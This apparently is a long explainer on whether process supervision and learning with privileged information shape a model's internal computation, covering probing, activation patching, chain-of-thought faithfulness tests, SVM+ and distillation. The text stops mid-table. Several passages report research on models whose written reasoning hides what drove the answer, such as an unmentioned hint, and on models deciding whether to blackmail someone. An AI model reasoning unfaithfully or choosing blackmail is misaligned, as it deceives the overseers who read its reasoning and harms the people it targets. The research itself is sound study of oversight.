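# Does supervising intermediate steps shape the internal process a model uses?

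## What step supervision is, and how to tell whether it changed the internal process

Step supervision, also known as process supervision, trains a machine-learning model on the intermediate steps of a problem as well as on its final answer. An intermediate step is any partial result or inference between the problem and the answer, such as a subtotal in a sum or a lemma in a proof. The usual alternative is outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer. When a model multiplies 12 by 34, outcome supervision gives it credit for 408. Step supervision also provides a target or a score for 48 (12 × 4) and for 360 (12 × 30).

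OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models (models that score another model's work) on a set of mathematics problems. One was trained on final results and the other on individual steps, and each was used to pick the best of many written solutions. The step-trained reward model picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI also claimed a safety benefit, saying that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse and "encourages the model to follow a human-approved process". But the reported comparison measured how well the reward models chose among finished solutions, not how the model that wrote them had arrived at them. Other evidence is needed to tell whether training on steps changes that internal process or only the written text.

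A language model takes a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text, and the next layer computes new vectors from these. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token, which the model appends to the text before starting again. The steps a model writes before its answer are its chain of thought. A trace is any one written sequence of steps, whether in training data or in a model's output. The internal mechanism, as distinct from the written steps, is the sequence of causal dependencies among hidden states by which the network turns an input into an answer.

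### Where a step can enter training

A step such as "12 × 4 = 48" can enter training in several places, and the place determines what the training score depends on.

| Route | What training supplies for 12 × 34 | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Information that only a teacher has | A second model, the teacher, has the worked solution. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, for instance its probabilities for 408, 418 and other answers | The student's outputs |
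| A target for a hidden state | A small read-out from a chosen layer has to give 48 | The hidden states at that layer, usually together with the answer |
| Text to imitate | The line "48 + 360 = 408" | The probability that the student assigns to each token of the line |
| A reward | The student writes its own steps, and a checker or reward model scores each one | The text that the student wrote |

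Only the hidden-state target acts directly on the network's internal states, while the other routes act on its outputs. Those routes also change the network internally, since its outputs cannot change unless its weights do, but the score does not determine which internal change produces the desired outputs.

### Two models, one text

Suppose two models both write "12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408". One computes 48 and 360 and adds them to get the answer. The other gets 408 another way, for example by combining a rough estimate of the size (about 400) with a rule for the last digit (2 × 4 ends in 8). It writes 48 and 360 because its training data had similar lines in that place.

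Training by imitation uses a loss, a number that the training procedure tries to lower. For a problem *x* and a trace with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ it is

L = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

and every term in it is a probability that the model gives to a written token. If the two models assign the same probabilities, they have the same loss. If both are nearly certain of every token, the loss is near zero for both, and further copies of the line give neither any reason to change. The loss can separate them only on problems where their routes come apart, for instance on longer numbers that defeat the rough estimate. Until training includes such problems, which of the two models emerges depends on which solution the training procedure happens to find.

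It is easy to produce networks that behave alike but compute differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two hidden units to carry the running result, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks of similar structure learned qualitatively different algorithms for addition on a clock face (where 8 + 6 = 2), and the algorithm changed sharply as the network's width or attention strength varied. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that language models do ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple pattern detectors rather than one step-by-step procedure. A model that only recites the steps is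 therefore a realistic possibility.

More testing of inputs and outputs does not always reveal the internal process. He and colleagues also built a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain with identical input-output behavior at a given delay, and proved that no number of trials limited to those inputs and outputs can tell the two apart. Recording from a single interior unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

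### Why writing a step can change the computation

Written steps still affect the model's computation, because a transformer computes each new token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written. A network with 40 layers performs 40 rounds of computation per token, however hard the problem is. Within a single pass through the network, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. In a multiplication problem, for example, layer 5 can't use a partial product that first appears at layer 30. Once the model writes that product down, it becomes part of the input to the next pass, and all 40 layers can use it.

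A transformer of fixed depth that has to answer without writing intermediate steps can only solve problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), it remains in TC⁰ even with written steps if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Longer traces lift this limit. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of T gates, a result that *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists among the main ones in the field. The construction in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a vocabulary of just 0 and 1, and each pass writes one bit that later passes can look up. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

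*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of elementary operations that a network can perform between two points that a person could read, such as two written tokens. The paper calls this length "opaque serial depth". Adding two numbers counts as one operation, and adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n*, because the additions can run in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum text length, the upper bound on this depth ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. Any computation that requires a chain longer than a model's bound has to pass through the text. This measure assumes that the tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training a model to solve hard problems weakens that assumption, because it rewards text for being useful to the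 model, whether or not people can understand it.

Models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing any steps. Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing any written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models such as GPT-5.5 reach 50% reliability on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this span has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Multiplying 12 by 34 takes a person much less than three minutes, so although the depth argument shows that some answers require written steps, it doesn't show that this one did.

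Extra tokens can also improve accuracy when they contain no intermediate results. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a meaningless string of numbers before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems from 45% to 51%. Pan and colleagues interpret similar earlier findings as a gain in computational depth, which seems doubtful given the theory above. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* treats padding tokens as width, or more parallel computation, and proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a polynomial number of them is still in TC⁰. Either way, a gain in accuracy from writing steps is poor evidence that the model used their content.

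### Four claims about a written step

A person who looks at "48 + 360 = 408" and concludes that the model did the steps may mean any of four things:

- The steps are valid: they form a correct derivation for the problem at hand.
- The hidden states encode them: 48 and 360 are present somewhere inside the network.
- The answer depends on them causally: with another partial product inside, the model would have given another answer.
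- The text reports them faithfully: what the model wrote is an accurate account of what produced the answer.

The reciting model satisfies the claim of validity but not the last two. Conversely, a model that miscalculates 12 × 4 as 58, writes 58 and answers 418 has produced an invalid trace that accurately reports its calculation. Because one claim can hold when another fails, each needs its own test.

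### Checking the trace

Validity is easiest to test where a program can check it, as in arithmetic or formal proof. Elsewhere, a person or another model does the checking and can accept a bad trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis it accepted blamed a buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) on null characters inside a string. Human reviewers rejected this because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

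Even a perfect checker would examine only the text, so it would pass both the summing model and the reciting model. The validity of the written steps therefore has to be kept separate from claims about the model's internal process.

### Probing the hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the hidden states of a network whose weights stay fixed. To look for the partial product, researchers run the network on thousands of multiplications, save the hidden state at one layer and position each time, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the partial product from the saved vectors. If the classifier is also accurate on new problems, that shows the hidden states contain information about the partial product.

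Reading a quantity from a network with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network small enough to check by hand. It adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, using three hidden units that hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output gives these units the weights 0, 1 and 0, so the answer comes entirely from the second. A probe reads *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the answer. Someone relying on the probe would wrongly conclude that the network adds *i* and *j* first and then adds *k*.

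Large models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials where a model output the wrong value from several candidates. A probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions.

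*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) comes closest to the present question because the training itself made the model encode the quantity being probed. After ordinary training on addition, a small Llama model held the last digits of the two numbers in readable form, but hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum. An auxiliary numerical training signal made that digit highly readable, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than the training examples. Someone relying on a probe would have judged the extra supervision a success, which was correct only as a claim about what the model encoded.

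Probes can also be wrong about whether information is present at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up a correlated feature instead of the target, and that one with enough capacity can score well on noise. In the multiplication example, any model has to represent the 12 and the 4, and a powerful probe could compute 48 from them itself. The probe's position also matters, because once the model has written "48", its hidden states will reflect that token whether or not it goes on to use it. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with their security traces. Their probes detected with high accuracy which reasoning steps a trace contained, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well.

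### Patching a hidden state

Testing whether a model's answer causally depends on a hidden state requires intervening on that state. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input and save a hidden state, then run it on a second input, replace the matching hidden state with the saved one, and see how the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If a patch from the Louvre run moves the model's answer from Rome toward Paris, the patched state carries information about the landmark that the answer depends on. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch doesn't change the language or the type of question.

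Arithmetic allows a more precise version of this test, because the hypothesis predicts a specific wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues run a network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the internal state that supposedly holds 1 + 2 with the same state from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If that state does hold the sum of the first two numbers, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, instead of 6 or 15, the correct answers for the two inputs.

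The same design can distinguish the two multiplying models. For example, we can patch the state that should hold the partial product 60 from a donor run on 12 × 55 = 60 + 600 = 660 into the run on 12 × 34. The summing model should now answer 60 + 360 = 420, while the reciting model should still answer 408. An answer of 660 would mean that the patched state had carried the whole result, so the experiment would not show whether the model uses partial products. A donor run on 12 × 35 = 60 + 360 = 420 would not work, because the answer would be 420 whether the patched state carried the partial product or the whole result.

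Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained with a kind of step supervision. The task was to judge the logical relation between two sentences, and the training data included labels for the relations between their component phrases. Both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but on new sentences BERT scored 88.5% and an older recurrent network scored 46.3%. Patching showed that BERT had partly organized its computation along the tree of phrases and that the recurrent network had no such structure, so the two networks had different mechanisms despite training on the same step labels. The labels clearly helped BERT, which scored 54.5% without them. But the patching covered only the version trained with labels, so it doesn't show how much of the tree structure the labels created.

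Patching misleads mostly when components are redundant. If two components each suffice for the answer, corrupting either one alone changes nothing because the other takes over, so both look irrelevant. For this case, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting from a corrupted run instead and restoring single components to see which of them brings the answer back. That experiment fails when the answer needs both components, because restoring only one achieves nothing. Some networks also contain backup components that become active only when the usual ones fail, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a related problem, in which a network holds two copies of a value and the probe finds one while the network uses the other. Intervening on the copy that the probe found then has no effect,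 and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network doesn't use the value. This is a real concern for language models, since Pan and colleagues report evidence that they use a direct shortcut and the step-by-step route at the same time.

Patching can also produce false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates an illusion that can arise when experimenters patch only some directions within a hidden state. Choosing the predicted answer well and comparing the result with a patch at a random position both reduce the risk of misreading, but neither removes it.

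### Editing the written steps

Faithfulness concerns the written reasoning, so the common test edits it. A researcher changes a number in the model's own trace, such as "48" to "58", deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three reactions, using a problem in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the edited step says 7 instead of 3. The model may carry the error forward and report 12 apples, ignore the edit and report 8, or notice the error, correct it and report 8. Only the first reaction shows that the answer followed the written step. The last two produce the same answer, although a model that corrects the text is plainly making some use of it.

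In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) edited the text of reasoning steps and, separately, patched the hidden states at the same steps, using chains of two to six look-ups among invented words. In Qwen3-4B, editing produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. They conclude that editing overstates how much the answer depends on the step, since the model may simply reread the altered text. But imperfect patching may explain some of the gap, because even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which should determine the answer, changed only 83% of answers as predicted.

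*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found a cruder source of error, which is that the test mostly detected where the answer appeared in the text. Many test traces end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of such traces cut the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was removed and all the reasoning was kept, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The test also examined how a model reads a finished trace, which may differ from how it writes one. Small models strongly tended to follow a wrong final line over correct reasoning, but this tendency had nearly vanished in a model with 32 billion parameters.

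Editing a model's reasoning can also understate how much its decision depends on that reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with the same meaning changed the decision far more when the model itself had generated them at that point. Handwritten sentences may have little effect because they differ from what the model would write, so Macar and colleagues recommend sampling replacements from the model.

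Even when an edit works as intended, it tests only the written steps, but a faithful account must also include everything that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening parts of these traces to a prompt without the hint. The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The written steps therefore influenced the answer, even though they never mentioned the hint that had biased them.

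## Learning with privileged information: what extra training information can change

*A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) formalized the idea that a teacher can offer more than right answers. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct label. Their framework, learning using privileged information, uses triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is an explanation or any other information about the example that is available only during training. For a biopsy, x might be the image, y the diagnosis and x* a pathologist's written report. For 12 × 34, x is the problem, y is 408, and x* could be the worked solution, 48 + 360.

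The student still has to end up with a rule f(x) that works without x*, so privileged information can affect the finished rule only by changing which rule training selects. Sometimes x* adds facts that x lacks. A surgeon's record of complications, for example, contains things nobody could have read in the patient's file before the operation. A worked solution, however, follows entirely from the problem. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, point out that when x* derives from x in this way, the best rule based on x* cannot beat the best rule based on x. In that case, the teacher can only make a good rule easier to find.

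### The support vector machine and its slack

Vapnik and Vashist built their method on the support vector machine (SVM), which sorts examples into two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Each example x is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. The SVM fits a flat boundary between the two classes. It computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is an offset, and the sign of the score gives the class.

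If one boundary separates the training examples perfectly, many others usually do too. The SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side, by making the weights as small as possible while every example keeps its distance:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

Often no boundary separates the classes. The SVM then gives each example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which that example may fall short, and charges a price C for it:

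minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

Slack measures how badly a rule handles a particular example. For an example of class +1, a score of 1.3 needs no slack. A score of 0.4 needs slack of 0.6, because the example is on the right side but inside the strip. A score of −0.5 needs slack of 1.5, because the rule puts the example in the wrong class.

### Why knowing the slack would speed up learning

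Statistical learning theory bounds a rule's error on new examples using the number of training examples, n, and the capacity of the set of rules the learner can choose from. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, h, the largest number of points that the set of rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, h is 3. If some rule in the set fits the training data without error, the error on new examples is at most of order h/n. If none does, the bound is the training error plus a term of order √(h/n).

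Halving a term of order 1/n takes twice as many examples, while halving a term of order 1/√n takes four times as many. Vapnik and Izmailov compare 320 examples at the first rate with 100,000 at the second for the same bound, since the square root of 100,000 is about 316.

Their explanation, which they call a guess, is based on counting unknowns. When the classes separate, the SVM uses n examples to estimate the weights. When they overlap, it has to estimate n slacks as well, so each new example adds an unknown. If an oracle supplied the slack that each training example has under the best available rule, the SVM would only have to find weights that satisfy constraints with known right-hand sides. The error of this "oracle SVM" provably approaches that of the best rule at the fast rate, of order h/n. The oracle reduces the number of examples needed to get close to the best rule's error, but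 doesn't improve the rule itself.

### Estimating slack from an explanation

No real teacher knows slack values, but an explanation may indicate which examples are hard. A pathologist who mentions abnormal cells "of unclear origin" has in effect marked the image as a difficult one. The method called SVM+ exploits this by replacing the n separate slacks with a single correcting function of x*:

ξᵢ = w*·x*ᵢ + b*

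SVM+ fits the decision rule and the correcting function together. It minimizes ½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*), under the same constraints as before and with the estimated slack never below zero. The setting γ limits how complicated the correcting function can be. If x* has 21 numbers, a linear correcting function has 22 unknowns, whether there are 100 training examples or 100,000. After training, the student keeps only w and b.

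For the fast rate, the correcting function has to be simple, because its capacity h* is added to h in the bound, which now contains a term of order (h + h*)/n. x* also has to be informative enough about the slack that some simple function of it comes close to the oracle's values. These conditions don't guarantee the fast rate, because the bound also includes the error of the estimated correcting function, which in standard situations converges at the slow rate, of order √(h*/n). Vapnik and Izmailov argue that a well-chosen x* can make this error converge faster, and they describe choosing such an x* as the skill of a good teacher.

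In *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), Pechyony and Vapnik proved a version of this argument for a simplified method called privileged empirical risk minimization (Privileged ERM). Empirical risk minimization means choosing the rule with the lowest training error. Their theorem gives the 1/n rate if some permitted correcting function exactly matches the loss of the best decision rule on every example that can occur. Without such a match, the bound still tightens at the rate 1/n, but toward the error of the best correcting function that the student can follow, which may be higher than the best decision rule's error.

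They also constructed a problem in which the teacher makes a provable difference. All examples fall on four points along a line, and two quite different rules have almost the same error, for example 24.8% for the best rule and 25.1% for its rival. With errors this close, ordinary training learns only at the slow rate until it has about 55,000 examples. When the teacher assigns values of x* for which no good correcting function reproduces the rival's pattern of mistakes, the fast guarantee applies from 12 examples on.

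This construction is relevant to the two multiplying models in the previous section, one of which sums partial products while the other recites them. We can infer that privileged information can influence which mechanism a model learns when two candidates fit the training data almost equally well, because it can count against one of them. But here it works through the candidates' errors, so a correcting function cannot distinguish two rules that give the same output for every input.

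### Handwritten digits and proteins

The best-known early experiment used verbal descriptions as x* in the task of telling handwritten fives from eights in images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. According to Gavrilov's *SVM+* (2012), a summary of the 2009 paper, an independent expert wrote a poetic description of each training image, and the researchers translated it into 21 numbers, including scores for qualities such as tilting to the right, stability and aggressiveness. The student received the pixels and the numbers in training, but only the pixels at test time. Vapnik's *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* reproduces another set of descriptions, which are less geometric. One describes a digit as "a sportsman or a warrior", and the coding scheme has 31 scales, including hot, mysterious and upward-seeking.

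Such descriptions, which include whether a digit is mysterious, are unlikely to be intermediate steps toward recognizing an eight. They could still help SVM+, which needs x* only to indicate how difficult an image is. According to Pechyony and Vapnik, the 2009 experiments, which also covered proteins and time series, showed a clear advantage over ordinary training.

In Vapnik's protein task, the student had to assign proteins to families from their amino-acid sequences, with the three-dimensional structure as x*. Vapnik reports that across 77 pairs of families, SVM+ brought no improvement in 11 cases and cut the error rate by a factor of at least 1.6 in 39. For one pair the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%, while for another it stayed at 36.2%. An SVM that could use the three-dimensional structure at test time made no errors on either pair. The structure was unusually favorable privileged information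 because, as Gavrilov notes, human experts use it to define the families.

The student's final rule still compared amino-acid sequences with one another, as the ordinary SVM's did, so the student did not learn to work out a protein's structure.

### Similarity control changes the weight of each example

Vapnik and Izmailov call the mechanism behind SVM+ similarity control. The name comes from another way of writing the SVM's decision rule:

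f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The SVM classifies a new x by a weighted vote of its training examples. An example's vote counts for more when the example is more similar to x and when its weight αᵢ is larger. SVM+ uses the same formula. It adds a second kernel, K*, which measures how similar the explanations of two training examples are and is used only in the optimization that sets the weights αᵢ.

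*Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM* (Lapin, Hein and Schiele, 2014) shows that an ordinary SVM with a suitable importance weight on each training example can always reproduce the solution that SVM+ finds. One number per training example is therefore enough to convey everything SVM+ takes from an explanation, however long the explanation is.

None of this work deals with written reasoning, so its implications for step supervision are inferred. Suppose a student has to classify proposed products, such as "12 × 34 = 408", as correct or incorrect, and x* is the worked solution. Under similarity control, the worked solution would affect only how much each training problem counts. It would never give the student the intermediate products, 48 and 360, as quantities to compute. If the student's set of rules contains a correct procedure for multiplication, and the margin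 is clear enough, the best slack is zero everywhere. Then x* has nothing to estimate, and the ordinary SVM already learns at the fast rate.

If the set contains no correct procedure, the best available rule may be the shortcut of checking rough size and last digit. That rule wrongly accepts 12 × 34 = 418, and such examples have a large slack. SVM+ would excuse the student's mistakes on them and help it settle on the shortcut sooner. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the approach a student learns from this kind of teacher as "whatever my teacher could not do, I will not do".

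### Knowledge transfer gives the student quantities to compute

The 2015 paper by Vapnik and Izmailov adds another mechanism, knowledge transfer, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's features from x. It has four stages:

1. Train a rule that predicts y from x* alone.
2. Find the small number of quantities on which that rule mainly relies. Vapnik and Izmailov call these the frames of the teacher's knowledge.
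3. For each frame, fit a separate function φₖ(x) that predicts its value from x.
4. Combine these functions into the student's rule, f(x) = Σ βₖ φₖ(x) + b.

In the multiplication example, the rule based on the worked solution is very simple because it only adds two partial products. The student would learn one function that returns 48 for 12 × 34 and another that returns 360, and then add their outputs.

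The method can need fewer training examples because each frame may be much easier to learn than the whole rule. If the teacher's rule is a single linear score, it has only one frame, and predicting that score from x is generally as hard as the original problem, so Vapnik and Izmailov expect no improvement from transfer. With this method, an explanation helps to the extent that it breaks the answer into simpler parts.

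They tested the idea on aerial video, where the task was to decide whether a snapshot of terrain contained a target. A low-resolution, wide-view camera supplied the 15 features that would be available in operation, and a high-resolution, narrow-view camera supplied 116 privileged features. The student learned to predict each of the 116 from the 15, then trained an SVM on the original and predicted features together. With 192 training snapshots, the largest number they tried, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between an SVM limited to the 15 features and one that had the 116 real ones. The benefit grew with the number of snapshots, but the predicted features still gave twice the error rate of the real ones.

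Unlike similarity control, knowledge transfer implies that the student computes the intermediate quantities, because its rule contains them, though this too is an inference. In the four-stage version, the answer depends on x only through the functions φₖ, so patching one partial product inside such a student would have to change its answer just as the previous section predicted for the summing model. We can't assume the same of the camera system, because its final SVM also received the 15 original features and could have relied mostly on them.

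Even in the strict version, training specifies what φₖ should output but not how it computes that output. A function trained to return 48 can use a shortcut, so the same question about internal process applies to φₖ, for a smaller problem. Where x does not determine x*, as with complications during surgery, φₖ can learn only the average value for patients with similar files.

Predicting the explanation may also be impractical. Lopez-Paz and colleagues observe that writing a medical report from a biopsy image is probably harder than classifying the image as cancerous or healthy. Their method, generalized distillation, avoids this problem by having the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features.

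### How far the theory reaches

Pechyony and Vapnik's proof contained an error. They claimed that when the student fits a decision rule and a correcting function together, the capacity of this joint problem equals the sum of the two separate capacities. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) gives a counterexample in which both sets of rules have VC dimension d and the joint problem has 3d instead of 2d. It also proves a corrected upper limit of about 13.8(d + d* + 1), where d and d* are the capacities on x and x*. This limit still grows in proportion to the sum, so the correction to Pechyony and Vapnik's binary case affects the constants in the bound more than its dependence on n. But the figure of 12 examples in the constructed problem relied on the faulty equation.

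Sharoni and Sabato study a version in which the correcting function marks training examples for the student to ignore. This would suit crowdsourced labels, for example, if x* revealed which annotators were careless. Their main result concerns how rich the privileged information can be. The best worst-case guarantee they can derive for this method can be better than the standard guarantee for training without x* only if d*, the capacity of the rules on x*, is at most about 2.25 times d, the capacity of the rules on the ordinary input. The ratio may well be higher than that when the student has low-resolution images and the teacher has high-resolution ones.

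By the same reasoning, the theory offers little support for using a worked solution in free text, at least if the correcting function has to be flexible enough to process it. A short code for each problem's difficulty would satisfy the condition more easily, but it would omit the steps. Sharoni and Sabato stress that their limit applies to worst cases, to one algorithm and to a loss that counts errors. They think privileged information might make optimization easier with the smoother losses used in practice, for instance by identifying outliers.

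The theory for knowledge transfer is weak in a different way, because its main assumption is close to its conclusion. *Everything old is new again* (2019) derives faster learning for linear predictors by penalizing the squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The result assumes that a good predictor based on x* can be transformed into a good one based on x, but practitioners usually want to know whether that is possible. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, make this criticism of the field in general. They add that the conditions for the fast rate in SVM+ apply to kernel-based rules but not to other kinds of model.

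It is also unclear whether the content of x* produced the reported gains. Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla (2014), in *Exploring some practical issues of SVM+*, tested this by giving SVM+ randomly generated features instead of real explanations. According to Provodin and colleagues, the results were identical to those of the ordinary SVM. Taken alone, that is how a sound method should respond to noise. Gavrilov notes that the possible solutions of SVM+ include the ordinary SVM's solution, so the method can fall back on it when x* is useless.

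The random features are more useful as a baseline. SVM+ has four settings to tune and the ordinary SVM has two, so the extra tuning could lower the error rate even if the explanation doesn't help. An SVM+ with random x* has the same four settings, so only an advantage over that version is evidence that the explanation's content helps. Vapnik's protein figures compare SVM+ only with ordinary SVMs. The camera experiment would need a similar check, with 116 functions trained to predict random targets, because adding 116 new functions of the same 15 features might improve a classifier regardless of what the functions predict.

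## Generalized distillation: teaching through the teacher's probabilities

In generalized distillation, privileged information reaches the student only through the teacher's probabilities. In the biopsy example, the teacher has the pathologist's report and might output "85% cancerous" for one image. The student has only the image and learns to output 85% too.

### The three steps

Lopez-Paz and colleagues define the method as follows:

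1. Train a teacher, f_t, to predict the label y from the privileged information x*.
2. Compute a soft label for each training example, sᵢ = σ(f_t(x*ᵢ)/T).
3. Train a student, f_s, on the ordinary inputs xᵢ, with the true labels yᵢ and the soft labels sᵢ as targets.

The softmax function σ turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The temperature T controls how evenly the probability spreads. Suppose a teacher scores three candidate answers to 12 × 34, with 6 for 408, 2 for 418 and 0 for 398. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, but the difference between the two wrong answers is now large enough to affect the student's training.

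The student minimizes

L = (1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ)))]

where ℓ(p, q) = −Σ pₖ log qₖ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the target p. The imitation weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the student trains on the true labels alone, and at λ = 1 on the teacher's soft labels alone. If the teacher turns out to be unhelpful, the user can lower λ and return to ordinary training.

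As with SVM+, the student never receives the intermediate products, 48 and 360. A competent teacher that has the worked solution would put nearly all its probability on 408, so at T = 1 its soft label would be almost identical to the ordinary label. This suggests that the method helps most when the teacher remains somewhat unsure, or when differences in its confidence across examples are informative.

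### Two earlier methods as special cases

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized distillation in 2015 as a way to compress large models. Their teacher is a large network or a group of networks, and the student is a small network that takes less compute to run. Generalized distillation reduces to this method when x* = x and the student's set of possible rules has much less capacity than the teacher's. It reduces to Vapnik's setting when x* is a privileged description and the student's set has much more capacity than the teacher's.

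Hinton's teacher is flexible and learns intricate patterns from a large amount of ordinary data, while Vapnik's can be simple and learn from few examples because the privileged description makes the task much easier to learn. Unlike SVM+, generalized distillation works with any kind of model and trains the teacher before the student instead of fitting both together.

### When a teacher should help

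Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain the benefit of a teacher with an error bound. Let R be a rule's expected error on new examples, f the true rule, and |F_s| and |F_t| the capacities of the student's and the teacher's sets of rules. They assume three learning rates for n training examples:

- The student alone learns slowly: R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O(|F_s|/√n) + ε_s.
- The teacher learns fast from x*: R(f_t) − R(f) ≤ O(|F_t|/n) + ε_t.
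- The student learns from the teacher at a rate in between: R(f_s) − R(f_t) ≤ O(|F_s|/n^α) + ε_l, with α between ½ and 1.

Each ε is an error that remains even with unlimited data, because the set of rules doesn't contain the target. Adding the second and third lines bounds the error of a distilled student:

R(f_s) − R(f) ≤ O((|F_s| + |F_t|)/n^α) + ε_l + ε_t

The teacher should help if this is smaller than the bound for the student alone. That is more likely when the teacher has low capacity, when its rules come closer to the truth than the student's, when α is above ½, and when the dataset is small. As n grows, the terms that depend on n vanish in both bounds, leaving only the ε terms. A distilled student can then do worse than a student trained alone, if ε_l + ε_t is greater than ε_s.

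This argument assumes much of what it sets out to explain. Lopez-Paz and colleagues support α > ½ by pointing out that a soft label gives a real number for every class, while a hard label only names one class. Provodin and colleagues object that the assumption is strong and hard to satisfy in general. Comparing upper bounds on two errors also doesn't show which error is smaller. Lopez-Paz (2016) reprinted the argument in *From Dependence to Causation*, in a chapter he asked readers to treat as a collection of conjectures.

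### Four simulations

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with four kinds of privileged information. Each example had 50 features drawn from a normal distribution and belonged to one of two classes. Teachers and students were logistic regressions, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs and convert it into a probability. Each of the 100 repetitions used 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples. With λ = 1 and T = 1, the distilled student learned only from the teacher's unsoftened probabilities.

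| What the teacher has | Teacher's accuracy | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Clean features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
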